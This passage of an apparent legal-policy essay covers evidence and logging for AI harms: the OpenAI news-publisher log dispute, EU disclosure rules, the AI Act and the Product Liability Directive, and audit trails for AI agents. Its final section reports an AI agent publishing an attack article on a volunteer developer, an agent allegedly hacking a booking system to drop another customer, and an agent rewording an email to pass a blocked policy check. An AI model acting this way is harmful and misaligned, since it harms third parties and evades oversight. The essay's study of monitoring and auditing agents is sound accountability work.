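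The two sides agreed to end the general order. Their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue keeping conversations from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, mostly small news sites. This hold does not affect almost all users, but it preserves only evidence that the publishers knew to ask for.

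### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked to read 120 million logged conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing names and other details that point to a person.

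In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied articles. That leaves at most 2,000 that did. Wang relied on the size of the sample, the de-identification and a protective order as safeguards. She also held that conversations without any of the publishers' articles could be relevant to fair use, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

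OpenAI's own defence has since shown why the irrelevant conversations matter. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told the court its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. Without the whole sample, the publishers could not look for copies that the expert missed. A sample of one million would have had a 30% chance of containing no such output. If the same rate held across 20 billion conversations, there would be 24,000 copies, so one side could accurately call copying rare while the other accurately said that it had happened thousands of times.

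Sampling keeps most users' conversations out of the lawsuit but doesn't protect the privacy of the people in the sample. The sample also lacks anything missing from the data it was drawn from. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the main sample of 20 million conversations excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' chats. It therefore contains none of the deleted conversations that the 2025 order saved.

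De-identifying free text is difficult, because a user who describes her illness, her job and her divorce may be recognisable without her name. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the case, calls "anonymized data" a meaningless term for this reason. That goes too far for data that only a few experts can see, but the logs still carry a privacy risk.

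Removing more text can destroy the evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in a motion for sanctions, quote Wang as saying that this made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. News articles are full of names, so a tool that removes names will damage copied articles in particular. To find articles in OpenAI's training data, the two sides agreed to look for matching runs of six words, Cen and colleagues report. If a redaction tool removed one word in five at random, only

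0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

of such runs would survive.

Restricting access avoids some of this damage because the experts can work with fuller text. But the protective order can't help a user whose conversation an expert recognises. OpenAI set stricter limits for the training data, letting the publishers' experts search it only on OpenAI's own equipment, in a single room in San Francisco. In November 2024 the experts' programs and results were lost from one of the machines. The experts had spent over 150 hours on the work, and each side blamed the other for the loss. A secure room reduces the risk of a leak, but if the defendant runs it, the claimant has to rely on the defendant to keep the evidence safe.

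ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 78 million and 10 million logs. That brings the total to 108 million, close to the publishers' original request. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. They may therefore show more copying than later logs.

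The publishers' motion, filed in July, alleges that OpenAI could always search its logs but told the court it could not. It also alleges that the company kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including more than a million it had selected for the sample, which it replaced with others. A processing error led it to replace another 731,402. Replacements don't skew the sample if the lost conversations were a random selection, but the publishers say that the result underrepresents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine practice. The parties have asked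 Stein to decide on fair use without a trial, and he has not yet done so, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticizes OpenAI's appeal to privacy. He argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Collecting less would protect users, but if OpenAI had kept no conversations, the publishers would have had no record of what ChatGPT produced for anyone but themselves.

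### Other applicants' and colleagues' records

A rejected applicant who suspects disparate impact needs other people's records, which her right to her own data does not cover. She needs a few columns of a table rather than private conversations, so her request is less intrusive than the publishers' in that respect. But even a few columns can identify people. If 200 applicants are sorted by five age bands, two sexes, six ethnic groups and whether they are disabled, there are 120 possible combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average.

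European companies sometimes cite the GDPR to justify withholding such records. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this argument in *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023). The contractor, known as Fastec, wanted payment for an office building, but its customer, Nycander, thought the bill included hours nobody had worked. Swedish tax law required an electronic register of everyone on the site and their working times. Nycander asked for the register, and Fastec objected that it had collected the data only for tax inspections.

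The Court held that the GDPR applies when a judge orders such a document, but does not rule out using it for a new purpose. The judge has to weigh the workers' privacy against the parties' right to the evidence they need, and must check

1. whether the personal data are relevant to the dispute;
2. whether a less intrusive kind of evidence, such as a few witnesses, would do;
3. whether part of the data would be enough, perhaps with pseudonyms in place of names;
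4. whether to limit public access or forbid the parties to use the data for anything else.

The judge may look at the data before deciding how much of it the other side sees. The Court later applied this procedure to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In December 2023 the Supreme Court of Sweden (2023) ordered production of the register with names but without identity numbers. It considered the data not very sensitive, and Nycander had not explained why it needed the numbers.

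This ruling can help a discrimination claimant. Witnesses can't replace the figures for a whole group of applicants, so the second check should favour her. The third may do her case little harm, because pass rates can be compared without names. But files on health or ethnicity are far more sensitive than records of working hours, so the judge may give more weight to their privacy. The ruling doesn't give her a new right to documents. She still needs a national rule that lets a court order their disclosure, and *Kelly*, the Dublin case about university places, shows that EU equality law doesn't supply one.

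France has such a rule, and it applies even before a lawsuit begins if the person has a legitimate reason to secure evidence. In March 2023 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and employment disputes, upheld an order requiring an employer to give a woman eight men's payslips, with everything blacked out except their names, job classifications and pay. She believed the employer had paid her less than men in comparable posts. In October 2024 the court added that judges must have employers black out any personal details a claimant doesn't need, whether or not anyone asks, and must forbid the claimant to use the rest for any other purpose.

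The names helped the woman check whether the men's work was comparable to hers. Someone challenging a screening tool would need a version of the French order that covers thousands of applicants instead of eight and uses codes instead of names. In both cases, the court decides which columns the claimant needs and hides the others.

### When nobody recorded race or disability

A court order can't recover data that an employer never recorded. The GDPR prohibits employers from processing data about ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies. The exception for legal claims lets a claimant use such data in court, but by then it is usually too late to collect it from everyone who applied.

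Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing facts. A method that US regulators have used for car loans, where lenders generally may not ask about race, combines surnames with addresses:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

If 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in her area, the estimated probability that she belongs to B rises from 40% to (3 × 0.4) / (3 × 0.4 + 0.6), or 67%. In December 2022 France's Cour de cassation accepted a cruder version of this method when it let a worker rely on figures that sorted a company's staff by whether their surnames sounded European.

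Mistakes in such estimates usually make discrimination look smaller than it is. Say a tool passes 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and 80% of the people whom the statistician places in each group really belong there. The measured rates are then

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36% for A

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% for B

The estimated gap is 12 points, when the true gap is 20. A claimant may still win with the lower figure, but an employer whose estimated gap is small can't conclude that its tool is fair. Surnames and addresses are also almost useless for inferring whether someone has a disability. An expert could write to former applicants and ask them, but those who feel mistreated may be more likely to reply.

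### Designs that ease the conflict, and their costs

Employers can collect protected characteristics without showing them to the people or software making the decision. Applicants fill in a separate form, and the employer stores the answers under a code in a file that neither recruiters nor the screening tool can open. Similarly, Northern Ireland has for decades required all but the smallest employers to record whether their workers and applicants come from the Protestant or the Catholic community. Such a file makes it possible to measure disparities, but a thief or a future government could misuse the sensitive facts it contains. Many applicants will decline to answer, especially about disability, and if they differ from those who do answer, the figures will be inaccurate.

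Pseudonyms reduce the damage if someone steals the file, but somebody has to keep the key that links codes to people, and EU law still treats the coded data as personal. If every employer in a case like *Mobley* gives the same person the same code, an expert can see that 50 rejections belong to one applicant rather than 50, but anyone with access could also piece together that person's job search across all the employers. A court could have an outside administrator create the shared codes only after a claim begins, but this would add further delay and another organisation that holds the key.

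A hold triggered by a complaint, like the one in the US federal rule on hiring records, lets a company delete records on a normal schedule until somebody objects. For automated decisions, it should freeze the model version as well as the files of everyone who applied for the job. The routine retention period must be longer than the time people have to complain, or the hold will come too late. If the complaint goes to the employer and the vendor has the scores, the employer must also pass it on at once. Other applicants pay for the hold with their privacy, since their files may stay in storage for years because of a stranger's lawsuit. Even rare complaints add up. If one rejected applicant in a thousand complains, and each vacancy attracts 200 of them, the company would have to freeze the records for

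1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of its vacancies. It could limit the burden by keeping only coded tables for the comparison group and deleting their CVs, though this would prevent anyone from finding errors in how the tool read them.

A neutral expert can analyse the full records and give both sides only the results. Someone has to pay the expert, and a single expert's mistake affects both sides. To help catch mistakes, the claimant should be able to propose her own comparisons for the expert to run, but each extra table can reveal something about an individual applicant. If the expert reports that 12 of 40 disabled applicants passed, and then that 11 of 39 passed when the count excludes a vacancy with one disabled applicant, anyone who knows who that applicant is learns that she passed. The expert can refuse to report on very small groups, which protects the people in them but makes discrimination against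 them harder to prove.

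## EU law: compulsory logs in the AI Act and disclosure in the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to log how certain AI systems run and to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or later. Member states must turn the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products, into national law sooner, by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Someone injured by a faulty insulin pump can use these rules, but a rejected job applicant can't, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination. The AI Act gives neither of them a right to see the logs, which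 the manufacturer may lawfully delete years before the time to sue runs out.

### What high-risk systems must be able to log

The logging duties apply to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, monitoring students during exams and deciding on public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Workday's screening features and Proctorio's exam software would probably come under Annex III if European employers and universities used them.

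Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs must cover events that are relevant for

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
2. helping the vendor (the "provider" in the Act) monitor the system after it goes on the market;
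3. helping the deployer monitor how the system operates.

The AI Act's list of purposes for logging does not include helping a person prove a claim. A log that helps the vendor find a fault may still be useful to that person, but nobody has to design it for her use.

The Act also leaves the contents of most logs open, setting a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the inputs that led to a match, and who verified the result. Even these records would not have supplied the figures missing in the South Wales Police case, because those figures required data on people who did not match.

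Article 12 doesn't make clear whether the logs of a hiring tool must include the scores it gives applicants. A vendor could argue that start times, error messages and version numbers are enough to monitor the tool. A regulator could reasonably answer that an employer can't monitor it without seeing the scores.

### Six months of logs, ten years of documents

Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs and Article 26 requires deployers to keep them, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a screening tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have the scores while the employer has only the list of people it invited to interview. Each would have to keep its own part, but a contract could still divide a decision record between two companies, as in *Mobley*.

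Both must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions keep their logs under the rules for financial records. By comparison, US federal law requires employers to keep hiring records for one year, and California requires four years.

A claimant could argue that the appropriate period for keeping logs must at least cover the time people have to sue. The six-month minimum would be enough for a rejected applicant in Germany, who generally has two months to claim compensation, but far too short for an injury with a three-year time limit. However, a company that keeps personal data for longer has to justify this under the GDPR, so many companies will probably keep logs for only six months.

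Vendors must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator could therefore still learn in the ninth year how the vendor designed and tested a hiring tool, but probably not what score it gave a particular applicant.

### Who can see the logs

| Who asks | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A competent authority (Article 21) | The logs under the vendor's control | It must give reasons and keep the logs confidential |
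| A public body that protects fundamental rights (Article 77) | Information and documents, and in some cases a technical test | It has to go through the market surveillance authority and keep what it gets confidential |
| The person affected (Article 86) | An explanation from the deployer | She has no right to logs, documents or a test |

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that enforce the Act. Before the 2026 changes, Article 77 let a human rights or equality body request documentation about Annex III systems directly from companies (European Commission, *Article 77*). The body now has to ask the market surveillance authority, which can obtain the material from the vendor or deployer. The new wording covers "any information or documentation", so it is more likely to include logs. But the extra step takes time, and a body that receives a complaint in the fifth month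 may get its answer after the logs have been deleted. The body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask a company directly.

If the documents don't show whether a company has violated fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. Such a test could have helped the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights find out whether Pocornie needed her lamp because of her skin colour.

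Only Article 86 gives the affected person a direct right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The accountant who received an unexplained rejection could find out whether software had scored her and what the recruiter did with the score.

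Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first if a decision falls under both. It also sets no deadline for the deployer's answer. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, wants official guidelines to fill such gaps. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse an explanation. BEUC warns that the right could become a "purely formal obligation" unless explanations identify the specific data used and how they led to the outcome.

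Even if the accountant received a fuller explanation, she could not check it against the log. But she can complain to the market surveillance authority, which accepts complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The authority can examine the logs and impose penalties, but it can't award her compensation. Complaints about some systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, go to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, much as a discrimination charge in the US requires an employer to keep hiring records. But a complainant can't make the Office issue that order, and the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

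### The delay and the unfinished standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duties in July 2026, just before they were due to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The reasons given in the preamble are late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt, so an employer could buy a screening tool in 2029 that never has to log anything. Most vendors update their software often and will probably lose the exemption eventually, but until then they have a reason to present each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities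 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's start date for the right to an explanation is still 2 August 2026, as given in the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, while an applicant could answer that Annex III already lists recruitment tools.

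The Act leaves the contents of most logs open, so technical standards will largely determine them. In October 2025 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards for the AI Act ready by the end of 2026. Two of the planned standards concern logging, and neither was finished by June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. iTeh's catalogue entry from early 2026, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard.

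The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must then review each standard. If the Commission approves a standard, authorities will presume that a vendor who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. On the June 2027 schedule, the Commission and the vendors would have less than six months before the first logging duties start. The standards will also affect later claims. If they don't require a hiring tool to log each score and the pass mark, it will be hard to fault a vendor whose tool doesn't log them.

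### Which harms the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product, so the vendor of an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer. People can claim compensation for

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
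- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally.

A discriminatory refusal of a job or a loan is not on this list. Under the directive's preamble, discrimination, privacy infringements and purely economic loss do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable. An applicant who developed depression after a rejection might claim for psychological injury, but she would also have to show that the screening tool was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court may well doubt that a biased hiring tool is unsafe in this sense.

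The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure or presumptions. If a member state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the new directive against a private manufacturer. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

### How a plausible claim opens disclosure

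Under Article 9, a claimant in court must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. This should ease the circular demand that Cen and colleagues describe, because she doesn't have to prove the defect to get the evidence she needs to prove it. A manufacturer could also obtain evidence from the claimant, such as a patient's glucose readings, if it shows why it needs that evidence.

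A trade secret does not automatically block disclosure. The court must consider the manufacturer's interest in confidentiality and can take measures to protect the secret during and after the case. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form if the effort is proportionate. For instance, a judge could ask for a table of insulin doses instead of raw files.

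Article 9 applies only to parties in the lawsuit. If a patient sues the manufacturer but the hospital has the logs, she needs some other rule to get them. Article 9 also does not create a right to evidence before she sues, although it leaves in place national rules that do, such as the French rule that helped a woman obtain her colleagues' payslips.

### When the court presumes a defect or its effect

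The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 makes this easier in five ways.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How a manufacturer might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The defect | Show by other evidence that the product was safe |
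| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect | Show that the product was safe despite the breach |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect | Show that something outside the product caused the malfunction |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Show that something else, such as an illness, caused the damage |
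| Proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Show that the product worked properly or that the damage had another cause |

The value of the last presumption depends on what "likely" means, which the directive doesn't define. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a patient's pump was defective. An Irish court normally decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the patient would win on this point without any presumption. A German court normally has to be fully convinced, so she would lose unless 60% counts as likely. If "likely" means more than 50%, the presumption adds little in Ireland but a lot in Germany.

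Article 10 lets the manufacturer rebut every presumption but doesn't specify how strong the rebuttal evidence must be. A presumption helps the claimant much less if the manufacturer only has to raise serious doubt, as many Dutch lawyers believe is enough in discrimination cases, than if it has to prove that its product was safe.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours the system's owner. Between 1999 and 2015 they convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, often because Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, showed money missing. Parliament quashed hundreds of these convictions in 2024 but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it in January 2025.

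### Deleted in month six, discovered in month nine

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin in 2029. The pump is a high-risk product under Annex I, and its manufacturer stores the logs. At first the patient thinks she ate too little.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The overdose puts her in hospital, and the manufacturer has a log of the dose and the readings behind it |
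| 6 | The manufacturer deletes the log after the minimum period |
| 9 | A specialist identifies the pump's software as the probable cause |
| 45 | Her time to sue runs out |

The directive gives her three years from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. If that day falls in month 9, she has until month 45, 39 months after the log disappeared. A court might decide that she should have suspected the pump from the start, but she would still have two and a half years after the log disappeared.

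She sues in month 12 and asks for the log, but the manufacturer answers that it no longer exists. The presumption for failing to disclose probably doesn't help her, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. She could reply that a company should not escape the presumption by deleting the evidence first. This argument is strong if the manufacturer knew she might sue, but much weaker if it followed a lawful deletion schedule and had heard nothing from her. Unlike US law, the directive contains no duty to preserve evidence, and it doesn't address evidence that a company once had but no longer has. She could also argue that six months was not an "appropriate" period for a pump that can cause serious injuries, and that the deletion was therefore unlawful.

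According to the directive's preamble, the presumption of defectiveness for breaking a safety rule covers products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. A pump that can't log would therefore be presumed defective, but a pump whose manufacturer deletes every log after six months would not. Deleting a log in month 4 would break Article 19 of the AI Act, but it is unclear whether the presumption would then apply, because Article 19 regulates the manufacturer's conduct, while the presumption concerns whether the product complies. The AI Act would not have required any logs if the manufacturer first sold this model before August 2028 and never significantly changed it.

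She could try to show an obvious malfunction. That might work if the pump had emptied its reservoir at once, but a dose 40% too high may look like an ordinary response to a wrong reading. The presumption of a causal link doesn't help until she has established the defect.

Her best chance is the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. Article 10 mentions technical or scientific complexity "in particular", which leaves room for other difficulties, and a court could count the missing log among them. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with her hospital blood tests, the readings stored on her phone, other patients' reports or a recall of the pump. The manufacturer would also find the presumption harder to rebut, since it couldn't use the log to show that the pump had worked correctly.

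She could have avoided much of this difficulty by asking for her data under the GDPR before month 6, but she had no reason to suspect the pump then. Member states can't easily close the gap in their own product liability laws. Article 3 forbids them to give injured people more or less protection than the directive does, unless the directive provides otherwise. They may have more freedom under their general rules of evidence, but the directive doesn't specify how much.

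### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have applied to deployers as well as vendors, and to any harm for which national law allows compensation. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before a lawsuit if the company had refused the person's request for it. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the duty of care at issue. Another presumption would have treated a company's fault as the cause of what the AI system did. For example, if an employer had ignored the instructions for a screening tool, and this was reasonably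 likely to have affected an applicant's score, the court could have presumed that it did. The applicant would still have had to prove that the score was why she didn't get the job.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that withdrawing it would leave legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. Supporters wanted common rules in place of 27 national ones, and help for people whose harms the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules should take effect before the EU added another law, and that the proposal would lead to more lawsuits and higher costs. Some consumer advocates thought the proposal was too weak because people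 would still have had to prove fault.

Waiting made sense for injuries covered by the Product Liability Directive, which already provides disclosure and presumptions without requiring fault. The case for waiting is weaker for a rejected applicant, who after *Kelly* and *Meister* has no right under EU equality law to the records she may need to shift the burden of proof. The withdrawn proposal could have given her a way to obtain them. It is uncertain how well this would have worked, because the proposal covered only fault-based claims, and EU law doesn't let member states make compensation for discrimination at work depend on the employer's fault.

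The proposal would not have saved the insulin patient's log, because a court can't order a company to preserve a log it deleted three months earlier. Under the proposal, someone who became suspicious in month 2 could have asked the company for the log and, if it refused, obtained a court order to preserve it before the six months were over.

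## Audit trails for AI agents

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer. He could not find out who was running it, whereas Mobley and the Lokken family knew which company to sue. Researchers have since proposed audit trails for agents, which are records that let others reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority, and whether it followed the rules. Most of the proposals serve the companies that run agents and the auditors who check them, and few would give someone in Shambaugh's position a way to request the record.

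### An agent that nobody claimed

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement through GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026) reports that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, and that Shambaugh closed the request. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

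Shambaugh had only public traces to work with. He found from GitHub's activity data that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether somebody had told the program to attack him.

Six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication, and said they gave the agent short instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also released SOUL.md, a file of plain-English instructions that shaped the agent's behaviour and included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that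 the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

| What he needed to know | What would show it | Who probably held it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent | Sign-up and payment details | GitHub and the companies whose AI models the agent used |
| Whether the operator ordered the attack | The messages between operator and agent | The operator, and in part the model companies |
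| Who wrote the combative instructions | Earlier versions of SOUL.md, with times and authors | The operator, if anyone |
| What the agent did in public | Its code, comments and posts | GitHub, where anyone could see them |

The operator said they had switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did. A US court can let someone sue an unnamed defendant and order a website to disclose who opened an account, but a careful operator may have signed up with a throwaway email address. The messages and the file's history were on the operator's virtual machine, where the operator could delete them. These records matter because they could show whether the operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, which would make a much stronger case against the operator than a failure to supervise.

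Other victims may not learn that an agent was involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, who might have seen only a cancelled booking.

A company with its own engineers can investigate for itself, which the fitness customer could hardly have done. When agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company reconstructed the attack. Forkast reports that commercial AI systems blocked the company's queries because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. AI Frontiers reports that investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI.

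### Five things an audit trail has to show

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from a company's agent that reads customer records and emails private information to someone who should not have it. They argue that an auditor needs answers to five questions, each of which corresponds to what they call a dimension of auditability:

1. What did the agent do (action recoverability)? An entry that it queried a database is of little use without the query and the result.
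2. In what context did it act (lifecycle coverage)? The email looks harmless if the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and the agent had tried again with different wording.
3. Did it follow the rules (policy checkability)? If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check a rule that requires approval, however many events the log contains.
4. Who was responsible (responsibility attribution)? The answer has to cover the people, agents and tools that led to the action, as well as the program that finally sent the email.
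5. Can anyone trust the record (evidence integrity)? Someone may have changed it afterwards.

Rathbun's GitHub history did reasonably well on the first question and poorly on the rest. None of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed covered all five dimensions, and only two protected records against unnoticed changes. They also scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool acted on a model's output without checking it first. They argue that such insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not count missing logs, and a project with insecure tools can still keep reliable ones.

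Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks an agent's request to use a tool before the tool runs. Aegis allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a human, and records the request, the output, the time and the decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, which is small compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

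The delay is therefore too small to justify not keeping a log. False alarms may be a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. An agent that makes 1,000 such requests a day would lose only about eight seconds, but somebody would have to review about 12 false alarms. The researchers built all the tools they tested and have not yet fully audited a working system.

A gate like this could have held Rathbun's article until a human approved it, and the log would have recorded who did. But the operator chooses whether to install the gate and which actions it holds back, and this operator had told the agent not to ask.

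### From a vague promise to a checkable claim

Suppose a firm promises that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't say which period it covers, what counts as approval or where the evidence is. The proposed method is to settle four things before anyone looks at a record:

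- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would decide it, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The firm's promise then narrows to the claim that, before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved a permission that covered the email and named its recipient and attachment. This claim leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once. It can be checked against three logs: the agent's own, one from the server that issues permissions, and one from the mail gateway that every outgoing email passes through.

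Zhao's worked example, with invented records, includes four emails.

| What the logs contain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All three agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved the permission first | This email met the policy |
| Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server issued no permission | This email broke the policy, so the firm's claim is false, provided the server's log is complete |
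| No surviving log contains a permission, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's log, and a person may have used the same account | Undecidable |

An auditor can report that a question is undecidable and name the missing record, but a judge still has to decide the case. If the recipient of the third email sued the firm, the lost log would normally count against her, unless the court applied a presumption or drew an adverse inference. Zhao leaves open who should bear this uncertainty.

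The paper also proves that an agent's own log can never establish that the agent always followed such a policy. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent any. For example, suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with permission, and logged them. If it had also sent a third without permission and left it out, the log would be identical. Any method that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Since the agent followed the policy in only one of them, neither "true" nor "false" would be correct for both, and the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't change this. The log is even weaker evidence if the team can also invent entries.

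This helps claimants in one respect, because a single email sent without permission is enough to refute the firm's claim, while the firm needs independent records of every email to support it. In Zhao's example, however, the records are independent only in the sense that other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway. That may satisfy an auditor the firm has hired, but someone suing the firm has less reason to trust any of the three logs. The claimant's own copy of the email, with its delivery time, is a record the firm can't alter.

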